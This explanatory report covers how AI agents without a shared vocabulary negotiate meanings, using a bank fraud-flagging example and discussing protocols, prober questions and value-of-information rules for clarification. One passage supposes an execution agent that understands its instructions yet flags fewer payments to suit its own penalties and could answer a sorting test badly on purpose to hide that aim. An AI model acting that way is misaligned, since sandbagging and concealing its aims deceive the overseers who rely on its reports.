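# How AI agents without a shared vocabulary can agree on meanings, and how to check that they have

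## What it is for two agents to mean different things

An AI agent is a program that pursues a task by taking actions and exchanging messages with people, software tools and other agents. Most current agents run on a large language model. Two agents have a *semantic disagreement* when they use one term for different things, or different terms for the same thing, whether or not they notice. *Meaning negotiation* is an exchange in which agents settle how they will use terms with each other. The problem is older than language models. In the 1990s, programmers wrote agents' vocabularies by hand and had to make them compatible. The problem has returned because companies now connect agents trained and instructed by separate teams, and those agents mostly communicate in ordinary human language.

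*Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy agent that tells an execution agent to "flag high-risk cases". The policy agent counts any concern as high risk, while the execution agent counts only severe ones. Suppose the cases are 1,000 payments at a bank. The policy agent would flag 80 of them. The execution agent flags 60, all among those 80, and lets the other 20 through. It then reports that it has flagged the high-risk cases, which is true as it uses the term, and the policy agent assumes the job is done.

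Checking the flagged payments does little to expose the gap, because the policy agent would agree with all 60 flags. To find the 20 missing payments, someone has to search the 940 unflagged ones, and a reviewer who checks 50 of those at random has about a one in three chance of finding none. The agents differ on only 2 percent of all 1,000 payments, but that 2 percent is a quarter of the payments the policy agent wanted flagged.

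### Terms, extensions and ontologies

A term is a word, a phrase or a label in a data format. Its *extension* for an agent is the set of cases to which the agent would apply it. The extension of "high-risk" is 80 payments for the policy agent and 60 of those payments for the execution agent. An *ontology* is an agent's account of what kinds of things exist in a domain and how they relate, including the words that name them. The bank's ontology might include customers, accounts and payments, and the rule that every payment leaves exactly one account. In a hand-built system, the ontology is a file that an engineer can open. A language model has no such file, so others have to infer its ontology from its behavior.

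Schoenegger and colleagues define what a term means to an agent by the agent's behaviour. They show the agent a case, ask whether the term applies, and record assent, dissent or a neutral verdict. The term's meaning for that agent is the pattern of verdicts over all the cases, an idea they take from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine's *Word and Object* (1960). Including a neutral verdict lets them distinguish a contradiction, where one agent assents and the other dissents, from the milder situation in which only one agent has an opinion.

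This definition lets an auditor compare agents that are built quite differently without examining their internal workings, and it underlies statistical tests of whether two agents share a term. However, it leaves out the agents' reasons for applying a term. One agent may flag payments because the customer's address is new, and another because the payment was sent at three in the morning, yet for a month the two rules may happen to pick the same payments.

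### Meaning, fact and goal

Two agents can give different verdicts on a payment and still mean the same thing by "high-risk". One of the 20 missed payments was a transfer from an account whose holder had changed address the day before, and the execution agent may not have seen the address record. To check, we can give both agents the same complete file and ask again. If the execution agent now flags the payment, the earlier disagreement was about a fact.

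If the agents still disagree about whether a payment is "high-risk", the next step is to have each describe it without that word or any synonym, giving the amount, the age of the account, the change of address and any link to earlier fraud. If they agree on every item but still disagree about "high-risk", they mean different things by the word. Replacing the word with a rule confirms this. An execution agent that lacked only the definition will return all 80 payments when told to flag every payment with at least one recorded concern.

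It might also understand the rule perfectly and still flag 60 because its operator penalises it for false alarms. We can detect such a conflict of goals by asking the agent to sort the payments under the rule without flagging any. If it sorts out the 80 correctly but flags 60 when it acts, its aim differs from the policy agent's, and a better definition will not change that. The test works only if the agent answers honestly, since an agent with a reason to hide its aim could sort badly on purpose.

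The boundaries are less clear for a word like "high-risk", which is partly a forecast. Both agents may take it to mean "more than 5 percent likely to be fraudulent" but estimate the likelihood differently. Their extensions then differ even though they share a definition, and a record of which payments turned out to be fraudulent would settle the matter. Causes also overlap. An agent penalised for false alarms for months may come to use "high-risk" narrowly even when its answer has no consequences.

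### How two vocabularies can differ

In the mildest case, two agents use different names for the same thing. If the execution agent applies "priority review" to exactly the policy agent's 80 payments, a single *correspondence* resolves the difference. A correspondence is a proposed link between one agent's term and another's, and here the link is "same as".

Differences in structure take more work to resolve. The policy agent may treat risk as a property of a payment, while the execution agent treats it as a property of a customer. The agents then can't just link one word to another. They need a rule for deriving one kind of risk from the other, and any simple rule will go wrong in some cases, such as an unusual payment from a customer with a clean history.

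Vocabularies also differ in how finely they divide the same cases, and this could be what went wrong at the bank. Suppose the execution agent grades payments as routine, elevated or severe, and reads "high-risk" as another word for severe. The policy agent only separates "high-risk" payments from all others, and its "high-risk" covers the 20 elevated payments as well as the 60 severe ones. The correct link is that "severe" is narrower than the policy agent's "high-risk". A severe payment is therefore always high-risk in the policy agent's sense, but when the policy agent calls a payment "high-risk", the execution agent cannot tell whether it is elevated or severe.

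Finally, one agent may lack a concept altogether. The policy agent may watch for structuring, which is splitting a large sum into payments small enough to stay under a reporting limit. An execution agent that examines each payment separately has no word for this and cannot define it using the words it has. Someone must teach it the concept and give it access to the payment histories it needs to recognize structuring.

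*Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* (Burgess, 2026) uses Promise Theory, a framework from 2004 for describing cooperation between agents that cannot command one another. In that framework, each agent has its own internal language, and no authority can calibrate those languages without the agents' consent. Any two agents have some language that both understand, but a word in that overlap, such as "high-risk", may still mean different things to each. This difference is harder to catch than a missing concept, since an unknown word at least gives the receiver a reason to stop.

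### Ambiguity, missing detail and unequal context

Instructions can fail even between agents whose vocabularies match. *Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 18 agent protocols, uses the example "Book a flight to Springfield". A human travel agent would ask whether the customer means Springfield, Illinois, or Springfield, Massachusetts. The request is *ambiguous* because it has several readings and the listener must choose one. It is also *underspecified* because it omits the date of travel, which choosing a reading doesn't supply. At the bank, "flag" is ambiguous if it can mean either marking a record or holding the money, and the instruction is underspecified if it leaves open whether payments that have already settled count.

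Software catches missing information more easily than ambiguity. A booking form with a required date field will reject a request that has no date, but it will accept "Springfield" as a destination because the field is filled in. Ambiguity is in turn easier to find than semantic disagreement, because a single careful agent can list the readings of "Springfield" and see that there are two. The policy agent and the execution agent each see only one reading of "high-risk", so neither has a reason to ask what the other means.

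Much of the difference between two agents lies outside the messages they exchange. In *asymmetric context*, each agent holds information, instructions or history that the other lacks. Schoenegger and colleagues point out that even agents that start from the same trained model can come to use a word differently. Operators fine-tune them (train them further on the operators' own examples), give them different system prompts (standing instructions that precede every conversation) and update them at different times. The bank's policy agent may have a compliance manual in its prompt, while the execution agent's memory holds a year of analysts' complaints about needless alerts.

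An agent that receives a request for "my open cases" cannot work out which cases those are unless it knows who is asking, and that information can be lost when one agent delegates work to another. The cloud data company Eon moved three specialist agents behind Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol for such delegation. Its engineers reported in the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* (2026) that A2A did not carry the identity of the person asking, or enough information about where an answer came from for a second person to check it.

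### Grounding

People also have unequal information when they talk, and they mostly manage by checking for understanding as they go. In *Grounding in Communication* (1991), the psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan use *grounding* to mean the process by which speakers establish that they have understood each other. Grounding builds up *common ground*, the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that the parties share and take each other to share. On this account, a speaker adds to common ground only when the listener gives some evidence of understanding, such as an "uh-huh", a fitting next remark or continued attention.

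For Clark and Brennan, there is enough evidence of understanding when both sides believe the listener has understood well enough for current purposes. Their understanding need not be identical, and the same gap can be tolerable in one task and serious in another. If the bank wants a monthly chart of trends, flagging 60 payments instead of 80 may do no harm as long as the proportion stays steady. But each of the 20 missed payments is a violation if the law requires the bank to report every suspicious payment.

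The idea also explains why an agent's acknowledgement is weak evidence of agreement. "Understood, flagging high-risk cases now" repeats the policy agent's own words and is equally compatible with 60 and 80. The execution agent would give much better evidence by naming two or three borderline payments and the verdict it intends to give on each.

### What message standards settle

Engineers have standardised agent messages twice, in the 1990s and again since 2024. Both times, the standards specified the form of messages much more precisely than the meaning of their content.

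The Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML) is based on speech act theory, the philosophical study of what people do by speaking. Labrou and Finin's *Semantics and Conversations for an Agent Communication Language* gives a sample message in which agent A asks agent B whether spouse(adam, eve) is true. One field gives the type of act, "ask-if". Other fields give the language of the content, which is the programming language Prolog, and the name of an ontology that may help to interpret it, "bible-genealogy". The message does not include the ontology itself.

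Labrou and Finin then define each type of act by what the agents must believe, want or know before and after it. For "tell", the sender A must believe the content X and know that the receiver B wants to know about it. Afterwards the following holds:

Know(B, Bel(A, X))

That is, B knows that A believes X. Suppose X is "payment 417 is high-risk", where payment 417 is one of the 20. Once the policy agent believes X and the execution agent knows that it does, the act has succeeded by every condition in the definition. None of these conditions depends on what either agent takes "high-risk" to cover. Labrou and Finin also define belief relative to the agent, so "A believes X" means that X is true *for A*, in A's native language.

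FIPA-ACL, the later standard of the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, follows the same plan. It formally defines each type of act and includes a field for the name of an ontology. Naming the ontology could be enough for two agents to agree on meanings if one team wrote both and loaded the same ontology into each. Yuan and colleagues conclude that this dependence on handcrafted ontologies made the older languages too rigid for open-ended settings and expensive to maintain.

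The current standards drop the formal ontology. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects agents to tools and data. In the July 28 revision (Model Context Protocol maintainers, 2026), a tool call is a short structured record of the method, the tool's name and its arguments. The release announcement shows a call to a tool named "search" with the query "otters". The protocol determines where the word "otters" goes, but the calling model has to infer what the tool searches, and what it counts as a match, from a prose description.

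The July revision also removed sessions, so the protocol now treats each request independently. A server that needs to keep state across calls must issue an explicit handle, which the model passes back as an argument. The protocol itself therefore stores no common ground. If two parties have agreed on what "high-risk" covers, they must store that agreement themselves and supply it in each exchange.

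A2A, which Google published in April 2025, connects agents to other agents. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) reports that the protocol's first stable version was frozen on March 12, 2026, and standardises four objects: a card on which an agent describes itself, a task, a message, and the artifact that the task produces. The design assumes that a client cannot see the other agent's tools, memory or plan, so the client has to judge the agent by its card. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* defines a skill chiefly by a name, a description, keywords and sample requests, all as free text, and the documentation calls a skill "largely a descriptive concept". A message may contain plain text or arbitrary structured data.

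The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lists negotiation among its goals, but only over whether to exchange text, files or structured data. Its nine protocol-specific errors include ones for unknown tasks, unsupported file types and mismatched versions, but none for a term the receiver does not understand. A team could declare a shared vocabulary through A2A's extension mechanism. A few community protocols in Yuan and colleagues' survey explore shared ontologies or, as a next step, schemas that the agents negotiate between themselves.

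An A2A agent can pause a task in a state named "input required" and wait for a further message, and an MCP server can return a result of the same name when it needs a missing parameter or a confirmation. Yuan and colleagues are therefore a little too strong in their judgment that today's protocols lack built-in mechanisms for clarification, confirmation and repair. However, neither protocol gives an agent a way to discover that it has a question to ask. The execution agent at the bank would never enter the "input required" state, because it sees nothing unclear in "high-risk".

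### Why a common language is not enough

Language-model agents mostly write these messages in natural language. *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2025) explains that this keeps interfaces simple and lets people read the exchange and step in. It also gives the agents an enormous common vocabulary from the start, since their models learned from much of the same text. Burgess describes a trade-off between a small language, which can give each word a precise meaning but cannot express much, and a large one, which lets agents explain themselves and work around missing words. With a large language, though, agents may have to talk for some time before their usage settles, and it may never settle.

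Zhou and colleagues go further and argue that natural language is unsuited to communication between agents. A model's internal state is a point in a high-dimensional space, and many different states can produce the same sentence. The receiver cannot tell which state produced it, so the state it reconstructs almost always differs from the sender's, and the errors build up over a conversation. This loss is real, but it does not show that the agents mean different things. Two agents can differ in every internal detail and still sort all 1,000 payments alike, which is why Schoenegger and colleagues compare verdicts and do not require identical internal representations. Zhou and colleagues' argument would also apply to human speech, since no listener recovers a speaker's whole state of mind from a sentence.

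The more serious weakness of natural language is that it hides differences in meaning. If the policy agent had asked for cases in "class R7", an execution agent without that code would have returned an error or asked for a definition. But every language model has seen the phrase "high-risk" many times, and both agents already had a use for it, so the execution agent had no obvious reason to ask for a definition. The policy agent could have explained in natural language that it meant any payment with at least one recorded concern, but it saw no reason to.

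## Noticing a difference of meaning and asking about it

A transcript of the bank's two agents would contain an instruction, an acknowledgement and a report that the work was complete. An auditor who searched it for hedging, contradiction or requests to repeat something would find none, because both agents believed they had agreed. Asking them whether they disagreed would not help much either. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) treat this as a paradox in *Illusion of Alignment*, because people who know they disagree have usually said so already, and people who don't know cannot report it when asked.

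In their opening example, a technical lead tells an engineer, "Go learn Torch before debugging it." The engineer agrees and spends a week on PyTorch, a modern machine-learning library. The lead meant the older Torch, which runs on the programming language Lua and which the client still uses. Neither was careless, but they interpreted "Torch" using different background knowledge, which they never discussed.

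### Questions that expose a hidden disagreement

Liu and colleagues describe each participant by a public profile (role and expertise), a private agenda (goals the participant pursues without stating them) and a set of tacit assumptions (premises that seem too settled to mention). After the conversation, participant *i* would make some commitment on each issue *x* that the conversation touched. Write this commitment as c_i(x). The hidden disagreements are then the issues on which at least two participants would commit to different things, although the conversation ended in apparent agreement:

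M = { x : c_i(x) ≠ c_j(x) for some participants i ≠ j }

In the Torch case, *x* is which library to learn. At the bank, *x* could be how to handle a payment with one minor concern on record. The policy agent would flag it and the execution agent would let it through. The definition depends on what the participants would do, so it fits the earlier practice of comparing agents by their verdicts.

To find members of M, a language model called a prober reads the transcript and the public profiles. It writes a few multiple-choice questions about points on which the participants seem to agree, and each participant answers alone. If two of them choose different options, the prober has found a candidate disagreement. Fixed options let a program compare the answers, whereas someone would have to judge whether two free-text answers mean the same thing. For the bank, a prober might describe a payment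 from an account whose holder changed address yesterday and ask whether the instruction covers it. The options could be "yes" and "only if there is a second concern".

The participants answer alone so that they cannot adjust their answers to each other's, as language models do. *Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) studied agents that gave up an answer when a unanimous majority contradicted them. When the researchers hid the original answer, the agents' internal states still represented the fact behind it in all four models tested. The experiments concerned facts, not meanings, but an agent that yields on a fact could presumably also yield on a definition and keep using its own.

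A split is worthless if the options are badly worded, the participants have already debated the point openly, or an earlier question exposed the same gap. In a real meeting, the participants discard the questions behind such splits themselves. For automatic scoring, Liu and colleagues had GPT-5.4 discard them.

### How well the questions work

Nobody can list the hidden disagreements in an ordinary transcript, so the researchers used conversations written to contain known ones. GPT-5.4 invented pairs of colleagues with two to four differences between them, then wrote a conversation for each pair in which the colleagues never debate those differences. Gemini 3 Flash played each colleague and answered the prober's questions with access to that colleague's private notes. The test set has 300 such conversations.

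The score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (roughly, the share of questions that expose a planted disagreement) and recall (the share of planted disagreements that the questions expose). When the researchers told GPT-5.4 to list the hidden disagreements, it scored 32.2 out of 100. With multiple-choice questions, it scored 49.5. All nine models tested scored higher with the questions, by 13.5 points on average. The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to write better questions, which raised its score from 28.0 to 51.8. Its lead over GPT-5.4 is small enough to be chance (p = 0.14), so the result shows that a small model can match a much larger one at this task. The trained model still misses almost half of the planted disagreements.

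The probers are limited mostly by a lack of information. When given the participants' private agendas and assumptions, GPT-5.4 scored 82.0 and the untrained Qwen3-8B scored 75.8, both well above every model without that information. For example, the trained prober missed a planted difference in meaning in a conversation about an investment product, where a researcher and a strategist both praise "the attention model". The researcher means a recurrent network with an attention mechanism and the strategist means a transformer, but nothing either of them says reveals the difference.

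A company that runs both agents could plausibly give the prober much of the same advantage by showing it their system prompts and memories, but two companies that keep their prompts secret could not. The advantage would probably be smaller than in the benchmark, where one model wrote the private notes and the planted differences together.

A prober has to do more than look for ambiguous words. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-5.4 pick the four expressions in each conversation most likely to have several interpretations and write questions about those, its score fell from 49.5 to 9.7. It often picked a relevant phrase but offered generic senses as the options, and both participants' readings fell under the same one. A question of this kind would also fail with the bank's agents. Asked whether "high-risk" means "likely to be fraudulent" or "likely to be expensive", both would answer "likely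 to be fraudulent", and the question would not reveal the 20 payments. To reveal them, the options would have to separate the two agents' readings.

The simulated participants make the test easier than real use in at least one way. When the researchers asked them the same questions five times, the participants gave their usual answer about 97 percent of the time, because their private notes largely determined it. A working agent may be less consistent, so a single disagreement could be due to chance. Repeating each question a few times would show whether an agent has a settled interpretation.

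### Real meetings and teams of agents

The researchers also used the method in 18 working meetings with 43 participants. The trained prober found 2.89 hidden disagreements per meeting, against 1.89 for GPT-5.4 and 1.67 for the untrained Qwen3-8B. These figures include any disagreement that at least one participant judged genuine. Counting only those that every participant judged genuine lowers the trained prober's figure to 1.22. Liu and colleagues defend the looser count because sometimes only the person with the unusual reading can recognise the difference. That is reasonable, but the looser count also includes points that colleagues considered trivial or already discussed. The true rate probably lies between the two figures, and either one means that hidden disagreement is common. The study did not measure what harm the disagreements later caused.

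Not all of them were about meaning. In the meetings, 18.1 percent were "definitional", with one phrase standing for two things, as in the Torch case. Another 31.9 percent concerned the standard for judging whether a goal had been met, 20.7 percent the method for doing the work, and 16.4 percent the boundaries of the task. The "definitional" category alone undercounts semantic disagreements in this report's sense, because two people who apply different standards for "finished" would sort the same projects differently, as would two people with different boundaries for "the cleanup". Counting every category that could involve a difference in extension, which leaves out differences over method, raises the share to about 69 percent.

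The practical test for agents is whether answering such questions improves their work. The researchers tested this with teams of Qwen3-8B agents on two benchmarks. In BigCodeBench-Hard, two agents discuss a programming task and one of them writes the code. In HiddenBench, three or four agents each hold a piece of information that the others lack, and they vote on an answer after discussing it. After the discussion, a prober wrote questions and the agents answered them separately. If their answers differed, the agents went back for another round, in which each had to name the assumption behind its choice. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

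| After the discussion | BigCodeBench-Hard | HiddenBench |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 21.6 | 24.6 |
| Agents look for hidden disagreements themselves | 21.0 | 26.2 |
| Questions from untrained Qwen3-8B | 21.6 | 27.7 |
| Questions from GPT-5.4 | 25.0 | 33.8 |
| Questions from the trained prober | 25.0 | 35.4 |

Extra talk does not explain the gains. On HiddenBench, the trained and untrained probers each sent the agents back to talk in 89.2 percent of cases, for a similar number of rounds, but the trained prober added 10.8 points and the untrained one 3.1. When agents looked for disagreements themselves, they talked for more than seven extra rounds per task and gained 1.6 points. This fits the paradox, since an agent that cannot see a disagreement does not find it by looking harder.

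These gains cover few tasks, however. The 3.4-point gain on the programming benchmark is five tasks out of 148, and the 10.8-point gain on HiddenBench is seven out of 65. Teams of GPT-5.4 agents also improved with the trained prober's questions, by four and five tasks. Part of the larger gain on HiddenBench must come from agents pooling facts, because the benchmark is built around facts they have not shared. The smaller programming gain is more relevant to differences of meaning, because the two agents there read the same specification.

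### Models tend to guess

Most exchanges have no prober, so the agent that receives a request has to decide alone whether to ask what it means. Language models rarely ask unprompted. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models on 1,000 questions, 575 of them ambiguous, such as "Who played Annie?" when several films have a character with that name. Most models recognised 60 to 80 percent of the ambiguous questions when asked to judge whether they were ambiguous. But when asked the questions themselves, they gave an answer more than 95 percent of the time, and even the models most inclined to ask for clarification did so for only about 5 percent of the ambiguous ones. The recognition figure somewhat overstates the models' ability to detect ambiguity, because many of them also called a large share of the clear questions ambiguous.

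Those models belonged to the GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 generation. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 newer models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on pairs of tasks. The agent should act on one task in each pair. The other task has a single change, such as a missing parameter or an ambiguous action, that means the agent should refuse or ask. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both tasks correctly in 59.5 percent of pairs. Skill at ordinary tasks had little to do with skill at recognizing when to refuse or ask, so there is no reason to expect stronger models to improve at this automatically.

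Coding agents also tend to assume one meaning without saying so. *ClarEval* (2026), a benchmark that gives them ambiguous instructions, reports that this is their most common failure in single-turn settings. For instance, an agent told to "clean up" a dataset may always assume this means deleting the rows with missing values.

### When a question is worth its cost

Guessing is sometimes better than asking, and a short calculation shows when. *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (Fleming, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) discusses a travel agent that sends a booking agent the message "I need a flight to New York for next Tuesday." New York has three main airports. Suppose the booking agent believes, from past bookings, that the customer wants JFK with probability 0.5, LaGuardia with probability 0.3 and Newark with probability 0.2. Suppose also that the penalty is 10 units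 for booking the wrong airport and 1 for asking a question, and that replies are right 90 percent of the time.

If the agent guesses, it picks JFK and is wrong half the time:

expected cost of guessing = (1 − 0.5) × 10 = 5

If it asks, it pays for the question and follows the reply, which is wrong one time in ten:

expected cost of asking = 1 + (1 − 0.9) × 10 = 2

So it should ask. For the general rule, let *p* be the probability of the best guess, *r* the accuracy of replies, *L* the loss from an error and *c* the cost of a question. Asking is better when c + (1 − r)L is less than (1 − p)L, which simplifies to

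c < L × (r − p)

With these numbers the right-hand side is 10 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 4, so any question that costs less than 4 units is worth asking. Asking gains nothing once *p*, the probability that the agent's best guess is right, is as high as the probability that the reply is right.

This is a simple case of the *value of information*, an idea from decision theory. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, built an agent that uses the general version. For each question it might ask, the agent lists the possible answers, works out the best action after each one, and averages the values of those actions, weighted by how likely each answer is. It then subtracts the value of acting immediately and a penalty for asking, and asks only if the result is above zero. To keep the list of answers short, the agent asks only yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions.

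A simpler agent asks whenever its confidence falls below a threshold, so it ignores how much a mistake would matter. Suppose booking the wrong airport loses only 2 units because the ticket is easy to change. The expected loss is then 1 for guessing and 1.2 for asking, so the agent should guess JFK even though it is only 50 percent sure. Dong and colleagues compared the two approaches on a set of guessing games that mixed animals, worth 1 point each, with medical diagnoses, worth 10. When the penalty for asking a question was low, their agent scored 14.14, compared with 11.49 for the best confidence threshold they found.

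Whether an assistant should ask also depends on whether the user can correct it later. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026), the assistant compares the value of asking with the value of acting and letting the user object. It asked fewer questions when users could easily correct it. The method also did well where no correction was possible. In household cooking tasks with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk, it satisfied 56 to 59 percent of the preferences, while a model trained specifically to ask questions satisfied 44 percent and asked about five times as many questions. Ordinary reasoning models should have asked more when given more effort to think, but they asked less and apparently spent the extra effort composing an answer.

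Mistakes are easy to correct only if someone notices them. A traveller will see "Newark" on the ticket, but nobody at the bank sees the 20 payments that the execution agent let through, so the agent can't really act first and fix errors later.

Asking about everything is not a safe default either. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) compares several strategies on AmbigQA, the source of ambiguous questions that Su and Cardie also used. Models reached 63.5 percent accuracy with no special strategy and 59.8 percent with one built around clarifying questions, in conversations more than twice as long. Many of those clarifying questions were repetitive or irrelevant. The formula includes only a fixed penalty for each question, but a bad question can evidently also leave the agent worse informed than before.

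### When replies are incomplete or wrong

The 90 percent in the flight example was an assumption. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, recorded how people reply. Nineteen participants played operators who knew things a planning agent didn't, such as that a vehicle had to be back by 10:00. When the agent proposed a plan that ignored such a fact, 43 percent of the participants' replies left that fact out. When a language model played the operator, as in most benchmarks, only 7 percent of its replies did.

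An incomplete reply does less damage than a wrong one. Suppose 43 percent of replies about the flight failed to name an airport, and the rest were correct. If the agent guessed JFK after each incomplete reply, the average loss from asking would be 1 + 0.43 × 5 = 3.15 units, still less than the 5 units from guessing without asking. If 43 percent of replies instead named the wrong airport and the agent believed them, the average loss from asking would be 1 + 0.43 × 10 = 5.3 units, so the agent should guess.

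Differences of meaning tend to produce wrong replies, and more often when one answer is true than when the other is. *CAPTURE* (2026), a study of the memories of personalised agents, models a clarifying question much as above, with a fixed cost and a reply that is sometimes mistaken, but it assumes that the reply is equally likely to be mistaken whichever answer is true. Suppose the execution agent regards only severe cases as serious, while the policy agent regards any recorded concern as serious. The execution agent asks, "Do you mean the serious cases?" and the policy agent honestly answers yes. The execution agent takes this as confirmation that only severe cases count. If the policy agent had used the narrow reading, the same "yes" would have been correct. The errors therefore occur exactly where the two agents differ, and an average accuracy of 90 percent could hide this.

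An agent can ask about a particular payment, so that the reply doesn't depend on another vague word. If it asks, "Would you flag payment 417, where the only concern is a recent change of address?", a "yes" is unlikely to be misunderstood.

### When the agent sees only one reading

The rule c < L × (r − p) fails in the case that matters most here. Suppose the booking agent has never heard of LaGuardia or Newark and thinks JFK is New York's only airport, so it sets *p* to 1. The right-hand side becomes L × (r − 1), which is never above zero, so the agent never asks. It expects to lose nothing, while its real expected loss is still 5. Raising L from 10 to 10,000 doesn't change its decision, because L multiplies a gain that the agent believes is zero or negative.

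The execution agent at the bank gives its own reading of "high-risk" a probability of 1, so even a perfectly rational policy for asking questions will never lead it to ask. The agent can use such a policy to decide whether to ask about a doubt it already has, but something else has to raise the doubt.

One source of alternative readings is a language model told to propose them. The assistant built by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues uses this method before each decision. In the question-answering tests, a model suggests five possible intentions behind a request, and the assistant weighs only those. If the right reading is not among the five, the assistant doesn't consider it. Some evidence suggests that models overlook differences in scope. When Su and Cardie compared models' explanations of why questions were ambiguous with human explanations, the models mentioned scope far less often than people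 did. For example, the scope of "Where did fighting happen in WWI?" is ambiguous because the answer could be a continent, a front or a single battle. The two readings of "high-risk" also differ in breadth, so models may be slow to propose them.

Listing possible readings works better for airports than for risk. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, distinguish ambiguous terms from vague ones such as "tall", which have a single meaning with unclear boundaries. The vague part of "high-risk" has no short list of readings, only a range of places to draw the line, so it makes sense to ask about borderline cases. Gur-Arieh and colleagues are mainly concerned that a model that silently picks one reading also makes a decision that may belong to someone else. At the bank, the compliance department should decide where to draw the line, and neither agent has the authority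 to do so.

General questions don't make up for a missing doubt. In the planning tasks of Tang and colleagues, the operator could send at most 15 messages and answered only questions about a specific object, so "any other constraints?" produced nothing. *ClarEval* lists "Can you provide more details?" among its typical failures for the same reason. The planning agents therefore had to work out which facts could matter, and they were poor at it. To measure this, Tang and colleagues valued each hidden fact *h* by the loss that the safest plan could still suffer if the agent did not know whether *h* was true:

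value of h = the smallest, over all plans, of max(loss if h is false, loss if h is true)

If the same plan is best whatever the answer, asking has no value. The researchers paired facts that changed the best plan with similar facts that didn't. In one task, an earlier return time for vehicle 1 changed the best routes, but an earlier return time for vehicle 2 did not. Four leading models uncovered 39 to 52 percent of the facts that mattered and 32 to 41 percent of those that didn't, so they were hardly aiming their questions. As a result, 58 to 98 percent of their first plans were impossible to carry out, compared with 5 to 28 percent when they had every fact from the start.

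These cases involved missing facts, but the measure also applies to differences of meaning. It doesn't use probabilities, so an agent's overconfidence cannot distort it. For "high-risk", the operator or a prober would look for payments whose treatment depends on where the line falls, and ask about those. They would ask about the 20 payments but not the 60 severe ones, which are flagged under both readings.

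An operator can also stop an agent from setting *p* to 1. Suppose past audits at the bank found that one in ten terms that seemed clear to an agent meant something different to its partner. The operator could then cap *p* at 0.9 for any new term, however confident the agent is. With replies that are right 98 percent of the time, a loss of 100 and a question cost of 1, the rule gives 100 × (0.98 − 0.9) = 8, which is more than the question cost, so the agent should ask. Someone still has to find the borderline cases to ask about.

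### Agreeing on a schema before the task

Fleming and colleagues propose that agents agree on meanings before they start work. They point out that under current protocols, a booking agent that receives a vague request can guess, reject the request or ask for clarification. Each round of clarification requires another full run of a language model, and the same exchange may end differently if repeated. Long exchanges can also fail in ways that short ones don't.

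Their proposal adds two layers to the internet's stack of standards. The lower one fixes the form of messages, largely as A2A and MCP already do. The upper one, which they call the Agent Semantic Negotiation Layer, fixes what those messages are about. It relies on a *schema*, a formal description of the concepts, tasks and parameters involved in an exchange. Before the task begins, the agents discover, negotiate and lock a schema, which becomes their "Shared Context". Software then checks each message against the schema before it is sent and again before it reaches the receiving model.

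They argue for doing this soon by pointing to HTTP, the protocol of the web, which began as a simple way to fetch documents and then accumulated cookies, caching rules and sessions as needs arose. They expect agent communication to split into many incompatible private conventions if nobody standardises it first.

A schema can reveal an ambiguity that the agent has not noticed, which the ask-or-guess rule cannot do. A flight schema might require an airport code, a date, a class of service and a passenger. The message about New York leaves the airport code empty, so the software rejects it even if the booking agent does not know about Newark.

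A schema probably helps with some requests more than others. A language model has already learned roughly what a restaurant or flight booking needs, and will often look for a date and time unprompted. An open question has no such familiar form, so a list of ways the question could be unclear may help the model more.

If that is right, a schema would help least with orderly service requests, such as the flight to New York, which are also the easiest requests to write a schema for.

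A schema specifies what the agent should ask for, but the outcome still depends on the reply. If replies were never wrong, *r* would be 1 in the earlier rule. Asking about the airport would then carry a penalty of 1 unit instead of 2, and no reply would confirm the wrong reading. Real replies are less helpful, but the outcome can still be good if the agent learns of its errors. In the 22 planning tasks that Tang and colleagues ran both ways, the final plan was impossible to carry out in 7.6 percent of cases with human operators and 6.1 percent with a simulated one. But those agents could revise a plan after the operator rejected it, which many agents cannot do.

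A more basic limit is that the software checks only whether an entry is valid, not what the agent meant by it. Suppose the bank's agents lock a schema in which every payment has a field "risk" that must contain "high" or "low". Of 1,000 payments, the execution agent marks 60 "high" and the policy agent would have marked 80. All 1,000 records from either agent pass the check, because both words are valid entries. The schema's author could add a definition, "high: at least one recorded concern", which would help because a language model can read it. But the software still cannot check whether the agent followed the definition, and the agents may differ over what counts as a concern.

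A locked schema catches missing or malformed parameters and ensures that both agents use the same fields and permitted values, but the agents may still apply those values to different cases. Fleming and colleagues are therefore too confident that formal syntax and shared schemas together will eliminate ambiguity before the work starts.

A suitable schema must also exist before two agents can lock it. Fleming and colleagues criticise FIPA-ACL because its ontology field did not help agents that did not already share the ontology. Their own upper layer would let agents discover and negotiate a schema, which is straightforward if both already hold a suitable one. Two airlines' agents may well hold the same flight schema, but a bank and a newly acquired competitor may each have its own risk vocabulary, and their agents then have to work out for themselves how the terms correspond.

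## Working out a translation between two vocabularies in conversation

Suppose a telecoms company buys a rival and connects the software that runs the two networks. The company's monitoring agent describes each link between two sites as "working", "degraded" or "down". A degraded link loses some of its traffic, and a link that is down carries none. The rival's repair agent, which sends out engineers, has only the words "working" and "faulty". The monitoring agent counts 160 working links, 30 degraded and 10 down. The repair agent would call all 40 of the degraded and down links "faulty".

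Engineers usually write the translation between two vocabularies by hand and revise it when either system changes. In *ontology negotiation*, the agents work out the translation themselves by exchanging parts of their ontologies. Two agents with nothing in common could not begin, so every procedure requires some shared language.

### Asking about an unfamiliar word

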